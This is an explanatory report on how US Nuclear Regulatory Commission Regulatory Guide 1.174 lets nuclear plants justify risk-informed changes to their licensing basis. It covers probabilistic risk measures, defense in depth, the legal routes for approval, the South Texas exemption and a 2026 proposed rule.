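# Regulatory Guide 1.174: how US nuclear plants justify risk-informed changes to their licensing basis, and whether AI safeguards could be relaxed the same way

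## What the guide governs and the ideas it rests on

Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes a method for deciding whether a nuclear plant may change the requirements attached to its license when the argument for the change includes a calculation of risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, first issued the guide in 1998. The current text, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), is the third revision. It applies to light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant and make up the American commercial fleet.

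A common request is to test the containment building less often. This thick shell of concrete or steel around the reactor is meant to keep radioactive material inside if the fuel melts. Plants periodically pressurize the building and measure how fast air escapes. The test costs money and takes up time during a shutdown, and the building usually passes. Suppose a company must do the test every ten years and wants to do it every fifteen. A leak that opens a year after one test could then go unnoticed for fourteen years instead of nine. The NRC has to decide how much the change would increase risk and whether that increase is acceptable.

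### Requirements, probabilities and layers

The ten-year interval is part of the plant's licensing basis, which is the set of regulations, license conditions, safety analyses and commitments that the plant must meet. Two plants of the same design can have different licensing bases because exemptions and commitments accumulate separately at each plant over the decades. The licensee is the company that holds the operating license.

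Much of a licensing basis consists of deterministic requirements, which are fixed rules that a plant must meet regardless of the calculated probability of the accidents they guard against. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) splits risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Under the deterministic approach, engineers choose a set of accidents to design against and show that the plant's safety systems can prevent each one or limit the damage. They address the first and third questions explicitly, but they account for likelihood only in choosing the accidents and don't quantify it.

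A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) supplies the number. It is a model of a plant that lists accident sequences and estimates how often each would occur and with what result. Take a plant that loses its connection to the electricity grid. (The figures here are invented for illustration.) The connection fails 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years, and the plant then needs at least one of its two emergency diesel generators. If each generator fails to start once in 50 attempts, and the two failures have nothing to do with each other, both will fail once in 2,500 attempts. But contaminated fuel, or a mistake that a mechanic repeats on both machines, can disable the pair together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and because of it the analyst puts the chance of losing both generators higher, at 0.002, or once in 500. The operators still have a few hours to find power elsewhere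 before the core overheats, and they fail one time in ten. The frequency of the whole sequence is the product of the three numbers:

0.03 per year × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.000006 per year

That is about one such accident in 170,000 years of operation. The second and third factors are conditional probabilities. The 0.1 is the chance that the operators fail given that the grid and both generators have failed, and it would be too low if the storm that cut grid power had also blocked the road needed to bring in a portable generator.

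A full PRA contains thousands of accident sequences. Adding up the frequencies of those that damage the core gives the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. Core damage means, roughly, that the water has fallen below the top of the fuel and is not about to be restored. The second measure is the large early release frequency (LERF), the estimated yearly frequency of large radioactive releases that occur before people nearby can be protected. The NRC's typical examples are a containment that fails soon after the molten core breaks through the reactor vessel, an accident that bypasses the containment, and a failure to close off the containment's openings.

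ΔCDF and ΔLERF are the changes in these two measures that a request would cause. For the leak-test request, ΔCDF is close to zero because a hole in the containment does not normally make the fuel overheat. (Plants whose emergency pumps depend on pressure inside the building would need a closer look.) LERF does go up. Suppose that with ten-year tests there is a 1 in 100 chance that the building has a large unnoticed leak on the day of the accident. If only the test can reveal such a leak, a fifteen-year interval raises the chance to about 1.5 in 100, because the average leak stays hidden 50% longer. For the blackout sequence above, the frequency of a large early release then rises from 6 to 9 in 100 million per year, which adds 3 in 100 million per year to ΔLERF. The analyst repeats this for the other sequences, adds up the results, and considers the total increase alongside the plant's base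 risk, meaning its total CDF and LERF.

The sum covers only the sequences on the list, so one that nobody thought of adds nothing to it, however likely it is. The NRC's five-member Commission debated this point when it approved the white paper. Commissioner McGaffigan, borrowing from a letter by the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, added a passage to the draft comparing traditional regulation with PRA. According to his edited version, the strength of traditional regulation is its caution ("what if we are wrong"), and its weakness is that it cannot rank equipment or operator actions by their importance to risk. PRA can rank them, but its main weakness is incompleteness. This report later calls this problem completeness uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from risks that the model leaves out.

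Defense in depth is the older answer to that uncertainty. It means successive layers of protection, so that safety does not rest on any one of them. The NRC counts four layers in a nuclear plant:

- a robust design that keeps disturbances rare
- systems that stop a disturbance from damaging the core
- a containment that holds the radioactive material if the core is damaged anyway
- protection of the public outside, through siting in thinly populated areas and through shelter or evacuation

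The leak test belongs to the third layer. That layer exists because the second might fail in a way that no one has modeled, so a very low calculated CDF is not enough to determine whether the containment matters.

Safety margin is a related idea that applies within a single component. It is the difference between the conditions the component is expected to face and those at which it fails. If the worst accident in the design analysis would raise containment pressure to 3 bar, and the building would hold up to 6, the 3 bar difference covers errors in the analysis, weak spots in the concrete and accidents somewhat worse than the one analyzed.

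Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets out a "risk-informed" approach, in which the regulator considers the PRA result together with defense in depth, safety margins and engineering judgment. The NRC calls relying on the PRA result alone "risk-based" regulation, which the Commission does not endorse.

### From the Reactor Safety Study to the present guide

Most of the NRC's regulations were written before the Reactor Safety Study first systematically quantified the probabilities of reactor accidents in 1975. Experience, test programs and expert judgment shaped them. By the time the study came out, dozens of plants were already running under deterministic rules.

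A regulator who uses probabilities has to decide how low is low enough. The Commission did so in August 1986, in a policy statement on safety goals. Under these goals, accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks people face. One goal covers early deaths, from radiation doses large enough to kill soon after the accident, and another covers later deaths from cancer. Accidents of all kinds kill very roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal for early deaths is roughly 5 in 10 million a year for a person living near the plant.

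Calculating deaths directly is laborious. The analyst has to model how radioactive material escapes the building, spreads with the weather and reaches people, and each stage adds uncertainty. The NRC accepts such calculations in principle, but the guide uses CDF as a proxy for the risk of cancer deaths and LERF for the risk of early deaths.

In August 1995 the Commission adopted a policy statement calling for wider use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data could support it. PRA was to complement the deterministic approach and support defense in depth. One stated purpose was to reduce unnecessary conservatism in existing requirements. The Commission expected better safety decisions first of all, but also more efficient use of its resources and a lighter burden on licensees.

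In the same statement, the Commission wrote that the safety goals are "intended to be applied generically and are not for ...", words that the NRC has since quoted in comments on a later draft rule. Yet three years after the statement, NRC staff issued a guide to plant-specific changes with risk guidelines derived from those goals. The guide's wording reduces this conflict but does not quite remove it. A licensee has to show that an increase in risk is consistent with the "intent" of the goals, but does not have to prove that its plant meets them. The NRC treats a change that satisfies the guide's numerical guidelines as meeting that intent.

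The NRC staff published drafts in June 1997, held a three-day workshop that August and received about 40 sets of written comments. Commenters included 18 electric utilities and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, which sent some of the more extensive comments. The NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the notice that announced the final guide, records the main disputes. Some commenters thought the draft demanded too much for requests with tiny effects on risk, and the staff responded by adding a special category for very small increases. Others objected that the proposed standard for the quality of a PRA was needlessly high, and the staff stopped citing it. The staff gave less ground on uncertainty, which some commenters claimed a PRA inherently takes care of. The staff replied that a PRA covers only the uncertainties someone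 has modeled, and that licensees must address the rest separately.

The NRC published the final guide in July 1998 and revised it in November 2002, May 2011 and January 2018. The last revision, Revision 3, dealt mainly with defense in depth. The Commission had told the staff in March 2011, and again in March 2016, to describe the concept precisely so that everyone would apply it the same way. According to the NRC's notice of Revision 3 (2018), the staff also expanded the discussion of uncertainties and added material on new reactors.

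A fourth revision exists as a draft, Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1394. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Alignment of Licensing Processes and Lessons Learned* (2022) lists it among several guides meant to accompany a proposed rule on the licensing of new reactors. The Commission approved publication of a revised version of that rule in November 2024 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2024), but the NRC's list of these guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, still showed Revision 3 as the latest in February 2026. In July 2026 the agency proposed a much broader rule, which according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) would let plants use PRA results in deciding whether a change needs NRC approval.

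### Five principles, four steps

The core of the guide is a set of five principles. In plain words:

1. The change complies with the regulations, unless the licensee is openly asking for an exemption from one of them.
2. The change is consistent with defense in depth.
3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. If the change raises risk, the increase is small and consistent with the intent of the safety goals.
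5. The licensee monitors the effects of the change afterwards.

Only the fourth principle depends on a calculated number, although the NRC encourages licensees to use risk analysis to support the others too. For the leak test, a tiny ΔLERF would largely satisfy the fourth principle. The licensee would still have to explain why the containment remains a dependable layer when inspectors look at it less often, and how anyone would notice if it began to deteriorate. The list has changed very little since the NRC's original 1998 edition of the guide, in which the first principle also covered requests to change the regulation itself. Revision 3 mentions only exemptions.

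The procedure has four steps, which the NRC calls elements. First, the licensee defines the change and identifies every part of the licensing basis the change affects, along with the original reason for each requirement. It then carries out the engineering analysis, which covers defense in depth and margins as well as the PRA. Next it plans how to implement and monitor the change, and finally it submits the request. The NRC describes the process as iterative, so a licensee whose analysis shows that fifteen years between leak tests adds too much risk can go back and ask for twelve years.

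The NRC called use of the guide "voluntary" in 1998. Regulatory guides are not binding, so a licensee may take another approach if it gives the agency a sufficient basis for the findings that the law requires. A licensee does not need to provide risk information for a request that fits the staff's existing positions. When a request goes beyond them, the staff may ask for such information, and if the licensee declines, the staff will approve or reject the change on traditional engineering grounds. A licensee whose best argument is the low probability of an accident therefore has little to gain from declining.

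A licensee that brings a risk argument bears the burden of proof, so the NRC does not have to show that a fifteen-year interval is dangerous. The licensee must justify its methods and data as appropriate for the decision and document the analysis well enough for the staff to check it. The agency also expects licensees to use what they learn to look for places where requirements should be stricter, as well as for requirements they would like to drop. In 1997 the Nuclear Energy Institute worried that preparing and carrying out risk-informed changes would cost licensees too much for the relief they gained, and the NRC could only answer that this would become clear with experience.

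### Why the NRC allows only small increases

The fourth principle is stricter than it had to be. American nuclear regulation requires a minimum level of public safety, called adequate protection, which the NRC must reasonably assure regardless of cost. Most plants are meant to run above that minimum. The guide describes a "more generous" scheme that the NRC could in theory have adopted. Licensees would still have had to provide adequate protection, but they could have eliminated any measure not needed for it if the measure did little to reduce overall risk or if its continuing cost outweighed its safety benefit. Under that scheme, the owner of the containment might have asked to drop the leak test entirely, arguing that it cost more than its safety benefit was worth.

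The NRC chose to permit only small increases in risk, and only where enough defense in depth and margin remain. It gave two reasons in 1998 and repeated them almost word for word in 2018. The first is uncertainty. If a plant's PRA puts it exactly at the floor but is too optimistic, the plant is below the floor and nobody knows it. The second is that new safety issues keep emerging in design, construction and operation, even though the industry is mature. The NRC therefore concluded that reactors should routinely run at "a prudent margin above adequate protection".

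The second reason seems harder to answer. Better data can narrow the uncertainty about a pump or a generator, but it does much less about problems no one has found yet. Those problems mostly make the total too low, because it leaves out the missing accident sequences. Conservative assumptions elsewhere in the model may make up for some of this, but no one can say in advance by how much. On the other hand, the NRC's own description of the policy makes plain that plants keep paying for some measures whose safety benefit does not justify the expense. This is odd, because the guide grew out of a policy of cutting unnecessary conservatism.

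The two reasons also support having a margin, but they don't establish how large it should be. The NRC set the size largely from benchmarks it already used for other purposes, including the cutoff below which a safety issue is too minor to justify analyzing whether existing plants should make changes.

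## Defining the change and choosing the legal route

A licensee that wants to relax a requirement must first specify the change and identify the rules it affects. Those details determine whether the licensee needs the NRC's permission, what legal form that permission takes, and how the change satisfies the guide's first principle, which is compliance with the regulations. A low risk estimate does not excuse breaking a rule. The 1995 policy statement behind the guide calls for "compliance with existing rules and regulations" until the Commission revises them.

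### What the licensee has to identify

The NRC divides this step into three tasks. First, the licensee identifies the documents that the change might affect. These include regulations, license conditions, commitments, the technical specifications (the operating limits and test requirements attached to the license), and the final safety analysis report (which describes the plant and the accidents its designers analyzed). Second, it lists the equipment, procedures and activities involved, and considers why the NRC or the plant's designers introduced each requirement. Third, it gathers evidence from engineering studies, PRA findings, research, and operating experience at its own and other plants. It also has to check whether its PRA can represent the change. For instance, a model that treats the containment as either intact or wide open cannot be used to assess the effects of a moderate leak.

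The original reasons for a requirement matter because it may serve several purposes. The leak test exists to find leaks, but inspectors also examine the accessible surfaces of the containment before each test. A licensee that asks to test every fifteen years instead of every ten must work out whether those inspections would also become less frequent. If they would, the ΔLERF calculated in the previous section is too low, because the calculation assumed that containments would develop leaks at the same rate as before. Corrosion that an inspector would have caught in year ten could continue for another five years.

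The licensee then describes the change and its expected benefits. The NRC accepts savings in money and staff time and lower radiation doses to workers as benefits. When a change would raise risk, the benefits should be "commensurate" with the increase, but the guide has no formula for comparing the two.

The NRC also expects the licensee to propose any stricter requirements that its analysis supports, but this seems weak in practice because a company has no obvious reason to pay for an analysis that would add costs rather than save money. The NRC can impose a new requirement itself, but its backfitting rule generally requires it to show that the change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost, unless adequate protection or compliance with an existing rule is at stake. So a licensee can get a requirement relaxed by showing that the added risk is small, but the NRC usually can't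 tighten one for an equally small safety benefit. The process for imposing requirements may change, since a rule the NRC proposed in September 2026 includes an update to it, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), an article on the trade site ISSSource.

### Three legal routes

Nuclear plants constantly change their equipment and procedures, and the NRC does not review every change. The Atomic Energy Act requires a license amendment only for significant changes, and the Commission has wide discretion to define "significant" by rule. It does so in section 50.59 of its regulations, which sets out when a licensee may make a change without prior NRC approval.

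A licensee always needs NRC approval to change the technical specifications. For other changes, it applies eight criteria and needs approval if the change meets any of them. Four are met if the change would cause more than a "minimal" increase in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two more cover changes that could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new kind of result. The last two cover changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, or depart from an analysis method described in the safety analysis report. The licensee does this evaluation itself, keeps the records, and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. It may have to defend its reasoning if inspectors select the change for review. Regulatory Guide 1.174 doesn't cover changes that a licensee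 makes without NRC approval.

If a change fails the test, the licensee applies for a license amendment under section 50.90. The application must fully describe the change, and the NRC judges it by broadly the same considerations as an initial license. The agency publishes a notice, and anyone whose interests the amendment could affect may request a hearing. The NRC can issue the amendment before a hearing finishes if it finds that the change poses no significant hazard. Requests for longer leak-test intervals normally take this route. The regulation allows a plant with a good test record to test less often, but the interval itself comes from guidance cited in the plant's technical specifications, so the licensee can change the interval without breaking the regulation.

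If the change would conflict with a regulation, the licensee needs an exemption under section 50.12. The NRC may grant one if it is allowed by law, poses no undue risk to public health and safety, and is consistent with the common defense and security. The licensee must also show "special circumstances", for example that applying the rule to its plant would not serve the rule's purpose, or that compliance would cost far more than the NRC contemplated when it adopted the rule. The calculated risk helps support the finding on public safety, but it does not by itself establish a special circumstance.

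### The South Texas exemption

The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant near the Gulf Coast, used this route for a problem that had troubled the industry since the 1990s. If a large pipe breaks inside the containment building, water pours out of the reactor and collects at the bottom of the building. Emergency pumps draw it up through strainers and send it back to cool the core. But the jet from the broken pipe also tears insulation off nearby equipment. Fiberglass and other debris wash down with the water and can clog the strainers, so the break that causes the accident could also disable the pumps meant to control it. Fine fibers that get through the strainers can collect on the fuel.

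NRC regulations require licensees to show, with an approved type of calculation, that emergency cooling would work for a range of pipe breaks, including the largest. South Texas had installed bigger strainers but could not easily show this for every break. It could have replaced large amounts of insulation, but that would have exposed workers to radiation. In 2013 it asked the NRC to let it address the problem partly through risk analysis instead.

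The final version of its method split the possible breaks into two groups. Engineers estimated how much fiber a break at each of many locations would send to the strainers, and compared that with the amount a strainer had handled in a test. Breaks that produced less fiber than that passed in the traditional way. For those that produced more, the analysts assumed that cooling would fail and the core would be damaged, although some of those breaks might have been harmless. The risk from debris was then essentially the frequency of the second group. If, for example, those breaks occurred once in 5 million years (an invented figure), debris would add 2 in 10 million per year to the CDF.

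Here ΔCDF is the difference in CDF between the real plant and an imaginary one in which debris does no harm. This use is unusual because South Texas was not proposing to remove anything from the plant. The increase fell in the guide's lowest band, Region III, which is less than 1 in a million per year for CDF and less than 1 in 10 million per year for LERF. In July 2017 the NRC granted the exemption and amended the plant's licenses to include the new method in its licensing basis.

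Assuming failure in all the doubtful cases makes the argument much stronger, because nobody has to estimate how likely a partly clogged strainer is to work. The argument is weakest in its estimate of how often large pipes break. No commercial reactor in the United States has ever had a large pipe break, so the estimate depends heavily on expert judgment about how pipes crack and how often inspectors miss the cracks. If the true frequency were five times the experts' estimate, the invented figure above would reach the edge of Region III.

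The exemption was also narrow. South Texas still had to keep its pumps, strainers and cooling water, and to show by the traditional method that cooling would work for the first group of breaks. It was exempt only from having to use that method for the second group.

### Offsetting one change with another

A licensee can submit several changes together, in what the guide calls a combined change request, and ask the NRC to consider their net effect. If every change lowers risk, a qualitative argument may be enough for some or all of them. If any change raises risk, the licensee has to quantify each change separately and address its uncertainty.

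Suppose a plant wants to run fewer tests on a steam-driven pump that can cool the core without electricity. In this invented example, the change would add 4 in 10 million per year to the CDF. The plant also offers to buy another portable generator, which would subtract 6 in 10 million. Overall, the CDF would fall by 2 in 10 million per year, and the plant would save money on tests. The NRC prefers packages like this one, in which the changes affect the same system, safety function or group of accidents, though it doesn't rule out combining unrelated changes.

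A lower total risk doesn't guarantee approval. The package should not raise the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, turn minor sequences into significant ones, or create significant new ones. For example, the steam-driven pump might also be needed when the grid is working but the normal supply of cooling water has failed, and the generator doesn't help then. If such accidents already account for much of the plant's risk, the request is harder to justify even though the overall CDF goes down. Each change must also meet the safety principles individually, so a licensee can't simply offset a weakened layer of defense with an improvement somewhere else.

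The NRC also bars licensees from raising the risk from fairly likely events in exchange for lowering the risk from rare ones. In its example, a licensee should not offset a higher risk from ruptures of the thin tubes in a steam generator with better protection against earthquakes, even where both changes involve the same safety function. The guide does not explain why, but a large part of the reason is probably that the added risk would be fairly well known and the reduction much less certain. Suppose the plant above had offered earthquake bracing, again with a calculated benefit of 6 in 10 million. If its estimate of earthquake risk is three times too high, the real benefit is 2 in 10 million, and the package increases CDF by 2 in 10 million instead of reducing it.

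A combined request also constrains later changes. If the licensee wants to remove the generator five years on, it has to consider whether the reduced pump testing would still be acceptable without the generator, and say what it will do if it wouldn't be.

### The 2026 proposal

Under these arrangements, a licensee that relies on the guide's risk measures must bring its case to the NRC. A broad rule that the agency proposed in July 2026 would partly change that. It responds to Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump directed the agency in May 2025 to review and rewrite its regulations. The NRC (2026) published the proposal on July 16 and accepted comments until August 31, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*. Commenters had about six weeks to respond to the 553-page package, during a summer when the agency had eight proposed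 rules out for comment, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

Nuclear News reported that the final rule was expected in December. It was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

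Two parts of the package would directly affect the routes above. The first, a new paragraph 50.59(e), would let a licensee use CDF, LERF and the changes in them to show that a modification causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. If the modification also passed the other six criteria, the licensee could make it without prior approval.

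An invented case shows how much this could matter. A valve fails once in 1,000 attempts, and a cheaper replacement would fail three times in 1,000. The plant needs the valve to prevent core damage only after two other systems have failed, which happens once in 100,000 years. Under the current approach the licensee looks at the valve. Its likelihood of malfunction has tripled, and industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed treats anything beyond a doubling as more than minimal. Under the new paragraph the licensee could look at the whole plant:

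0.00001 per year × 0.002 = 0.00000002 per year

That is a ΔCDF of 2 in 100 million per year, which is tiny by the guide's standards.

In explaining the paragraph, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* refers to a "very small" increase in calculated risk but gives no figure for the largest increase that would still count as minimal. The accompanying guidance is in a draft guide, DG-1466.

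The NRC would require the change to maintain defense in depth and safety margins, and it refers licensees to Regulatory Guide 1.174 for both. The PRA would have to fully cover the change, and the NRC must already have accepted the model in an earlier application that it approved. The other six criteria in 50.59 would stay the same, so a licensee could not use a tiny ΔCDF to justify a change that introduces a new type of accident or breaches a design limit.

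The NRC justifies the change mainly by citing progress in risk analysis. When it last rewrote 50.59, in 1999, it did not allow PRA in these evaluations, but it left open the possibility of allowing it once the necessary methods and guidance existed. It now considers PRA mature and cites its use in maintenance, fire protection and the oversight of operating plants. PRA can also reveal weaknesses that a deterministic analysis misses. The agency argues that screening would become more consistent and predictable, and that its staff and the licensees could spend their time on changes that matter for safety. The valve example supports this argument, since a full license review of a change with so little effect on risk would be hard to defend.

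There is good reason for caution, though, because the new paragraph would be optional and licensees could keep using engineering judgment and qualitative assessments. A licensee could therefore skip the application if its calculation came out well and still try the older method if it came out badly. Adding PRA on these terms can reduce the number of changes the NRC reviews in advance but is unlikely to increase it, even where PRA reveals a risk that the older method misses.

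The conditions are also weaker when the licensee judges its own compliance. Deciding whether a change maintains defense in depth takes judgment. For a license amendment, NRC staff make that judgment before the change happens, and the public can challenge it. Under 50.59, the licensee makes it, and inspectors might not review that particular change afterwards. The licensee also judges whether the PRA covers the change fully, as required. The NRC may have accepted the model for decisions about pipe inspections but examined the parts dealing with control electronics much less closely. Small increases in risk could also accumulate. Regulatory Guide 1.174 calls for tracking the combined effect of successive changes, which is harder for the NRC when it first learns of some of them in a summary up to two years later.

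In the same package, the NRC proposes a more cautious arrangement for emergency cooling. Plants that adopt an alternative cooling rule, 50.46a, could also make some changes without prior approval if the effects on risk are minimal. But the NRC would first have to approve the plant's process for making such changes, and the plant would then have to report them periodically. Under 50.59(e), by contrast, the earlier approval covers the PRA model but not necessarily how the licensee uses it to make decisions.

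A related proposal would change when plants need approval for new safety analysis methods. A licensee now generally needs NRC approval to replace a method described in its safety analysis report, unless the new results are more conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. The Commission chose this wording in 1999 to keep control over the safety margins built into the old methods, but the NRC now argues that the restriction discourages plants from adopting better computer models. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve a licensee's program for testing models and measuring their uncertainty, and the licensee could then switch methods within that program. The approval would have to cover the particular kind of analysis, because the NRC does not think one generic program could suit every kind. However, a more accurate model will often show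 that a plant has more margin than the old model did, and the licensee may then want to use some of it.

The second part, section 50.220, would let a licensee propose an alternative to a fixed limit in the regulations without asking for an exemption. Many regulations contain such limits, on quantities such as temperature, pressure or radiation dose, which the NRC set using the knowledge it had at the time. The alternative acceptance criterion would be based on risk or measured performance. Section 52.220 would do the same for plants licensed under a newer set of procedures. The NRC considered revising the old limits one by one, but concluded that this would take too many resources and could disturb the licensing bases of operating plants. The NRC would keep a record of the alternatives it approves so that later applicants can use them. Another draft guide, DG-1464, covers what an application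 should contain.

This is a smaller change than 50.59(e), because the NRC would still review each alternative before a plant could use it. The licensee would not have to file a separate exemption request or show special circumstances. A plant in South Texas's position could perhaps have argued directly that its treatment of debris kept the public safe enough, without also explaining why the ordinary rule should not apply to it. The NRC says several past cases would have gone faster under such a system.

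It would also change what the first principle means in practice. At present, a licensee that can't meet a fixed limit has to openly request an exemption from the law. Under 50.220, a plant that met an approved alternative would be complying with the regulations. A risk argument could then help decide which rule the plant has to obey, so the principle would do less to separate whether a plant obeys the rules from whether its risk is low.

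## Checking defense in depth and safety margins

Besides complying with the regulations or having an exemption from them, a change must be consistent with defense in depth and leave sufficient safety margins, which are the guide's second and third principles. The licensee checks both during the engineering analysis, alongside the risk calculation.

The licensee compares the plant as currently licensed with the plant after the change. The NRC presumes that the existing plant has enough defense in depth, unless there is a known violation or flaw in the licensing basis. The analysis therefore only has to cover the effects of the change. The licensee may also achieve the same protection in a different way.

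The licensee considers each of the four layers: preventing disturbances, preventing core damage, containing radioactive material and protecting the public. A longer interval between leak tests doesn't make a plant more likely to lose grid power, and at most plants it doesn't affect the pumps that cool the core. It does make the containment less dependable, and it could make evacuation less effective, because people nearby have less time to leave if the building is already leaking when the core melts.

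### Seven considerations

Since 2018 the NRC has listed seven considerations for this analysis. The licensee should address all of them. If the change doesn't affect one, the licensee should say so and briefly explain why.

To check for a reasonable balance among the layers, the analyst asks whether the change would leave any layer too weak to provide an acceptable defense. The layers don't have to contribute equally. Suppose a plant wants to retire the water sprays that cool the containment during an accident, and offers to install a third diesel generator in return. If the generator halves the CDF, and losing the sprays makes an early containment failure 50% more likely, LERF falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). The plant would look safer on both measures, but the NRC could still refuse the trade because the containment would be a weaker layer.

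The NRC also prefers engineered systems to "programmatic activities" such as inspections, training and manual actions. The analyst asks whether the change relies too heavily on procedures to do what hardware did before, and whether a lapse in a procedure could stop the hardware from working. For example, a plant might disable a faulty automatic valve and post an operator to open it by hand. Posting the operator is a compensatory measure, a step taken to make up for a reduced protection. This could be fine for three days of repairs, but a permanent arrangement would probably rely too heavily on manual action.

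Redundancy, independence and diversity are ways to keep a function going when equipment fails. Two diesel generators are redundant if either can carry the load, and independent if they don't share fuel, cooling or control power. A steam-driven pump adds diversity to a pair of electric ones because it works on a different principle. The analyst asks whether the change reduces any of these and, if so, whether the risk from some type of accident rises significantly. For example, moving both generators to a single fuel tank would reduce their independence, because a leak in the tank could disable both. The NRC does not mean to rule out short periods with one generator out of service. The question of how long such a period could be had already come up in December 2016, a year before the NRC issued this text, when a generator failed at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona.

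Common-cause failure gets its own check. The analyst looks for four things:

- a new cause of simultaneous failures that the plant has no defense against
- a higher chance that an existing cause will occur
- a new link between components, which the NRC calls a coupling factor
- a weaker defense against any of these

Suppose a plant services its two generators in different weeks, so that a mechanic who makes a mistake on one might discover it before touching the other. Servicing both in one shift would remove that defense. In the earlier blackout example, the chance of losing both generators was 0.002. If the new schedule raised it to 0.003, the frequency of the sequence would rise from 6 to 9 in a million per year. But the PRA would show this increase only if the analyst thought to change the number. The NRC therefore requires a qualitative evaluation as well.

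In comments on a 2017 draft of the guide, Southern Nuclear, which operates plants in Georgia and Alabama, proposed that a licensee could make up for a weaker defense against common-cause failure by lowering the plant's total risk in some other way, for instance by making disturbances rarer. The NRC rejected this in its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*, on the grounds that lowering total risk does not defend against common-cause failure.

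Three physical barriers hold the radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that contain the reactor's cooling water, and the containment. The analyst asks whether the change would make any barrier significantly more likely to fail, or make it more likely that one event would defeat several. The rupture of a steam generator tube is such an event, because it breaches the second barrier and opens a path around the third. These thin tubes carry reactor water through a boiler that sends steam to a turbine outside the containment. A request to inspect the tubes less often therefore raises a problem that a request about an ordinary pipe inside the containment might not.

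For human error, the analyst checks whether operators or maintenance workers would have to take an important new action that they can't be relied on to perform, or whether their existing tasks would become significantly harder. If a plant raises its power output, for example, operators might have 20 minutes to start a backup pump instead of 30.

Finally, the plant must still meet the intent of its design criteria, the broad requirements its designers had to satisfy. One of the NRC's general criteria calls for an "essentially leak tight" containment. A fifteen-year test interval meets the intent of this criterion if there is good reason to expect the building to stay tight. Leaving a known hole unrepaired because accidents are rare would not meet it, even with a tiny ΔLERF.

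The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to delete this last consideration. It argued that the check is subjective because nobody has defined the intent of each criterion, and that licensees have to obey the criteria anyway. The NRC replied that licensees should consider intent as well as compliance. The institute's objection about duplication has some merit, since the guide says the compliance check might fully cover this consideration. The consideration probably matters most when a licensee requests an exemption from a criterion, because the licensee must then explain how the plant will still meet the criterion's intent.

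### What a risk calculation can support

Risk results can help show that the layers remain balanced, but the NRC says they "should not be the only basis" for that conclusion. The reason is completeness uncertainty, the possibility that a risk model omits failures no one has identified. The NRC acknowledges that traditional engineering analysis can't model an unknown failure either, but a sound containment still protects against one.

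If a plant trades containment sprays for a new generator, the generator helps in accidents that involve a loss of electricity, and the PRA fully counts that benefit. In an unforeseen accident unrelated to electricity, the generator is useless and the plant has only the weaker containment.

Despite this restriction, a PRA can still provide much of the evidence on redundancy, independence and diversity, because the main test for these is whether risk rises significantly. The overall evaluation of the seven considerations may also be "quantitative, qualitative, or both". The 2017 draft mentioned only a qualitative evaluation, and the NRC added the other options at the Nuclear Energy Institute's request.

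A change passes if it has no "significant" impact on defense in depth, but the NRC sets no numerical threshold for significance. It says a layer has lost too much effectiveness when it "no longer provides an acceptable level of defense", but it doesn't define acceptable. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether cutting the operators' time from 30 minutes to 20 is significant. The NRC staff use their own judgment of the whole application to decide. They can therefore reject a bad trade even when its risk estimates are good, but the outcome is harder for a licensee to predict.

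The Nuclear Energy Institute asked whether several small impacts could add up to a significant one. The NRC agreed and revised the text. But the revised text says that a change is acceptable if it has no significant impact on a single consideration "or" no significant impact on all seven collectively. Read literally, a change that passes the individual test would not have to pass the collective one, though the staff presumably meant "and".

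### Structuralists and rationalists

When the guide was new, people at the NRC were already arguing about how far defense in depth should limit risk-based arguments. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises the Commission, complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" were blocking changes that risk analysis supported. Its examples included new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and requirements for software-based control systems.

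The committee attached a paper by J. N. Sorensen, George Apostolakis and two colleagues, who distinguished two views of defense in depth. On the "structuralist" view, engineers repeatedly ask what happens if a given barrier or safety feature fails, and provide for that case. On the "rationalist" view, regulators first set numerical limits on risk. Analysts then calculate whether a plant meets them and how uncertain the answer is, and the plant gets extra protection where needed to make up for the uncertainty.

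The structuralist and rationalist views lead to different requirements when the calculated risk is tiny. Imagine a reactor with a CDF of 1 in 100 million per year. Even if every core-damage accident caused a large early release, LERF would be only a thousandth of the 1 in 100,000 per year that the ACRS cited as an acceptable value. A structuralist would still require a containment and an evacuation plan, regardless of the calculated probability of needing them. A rationalist would ask how certain the calculation is, and if it were certain enough, the plant could do without a containment. The ACRS accepted that this was "conceivable".

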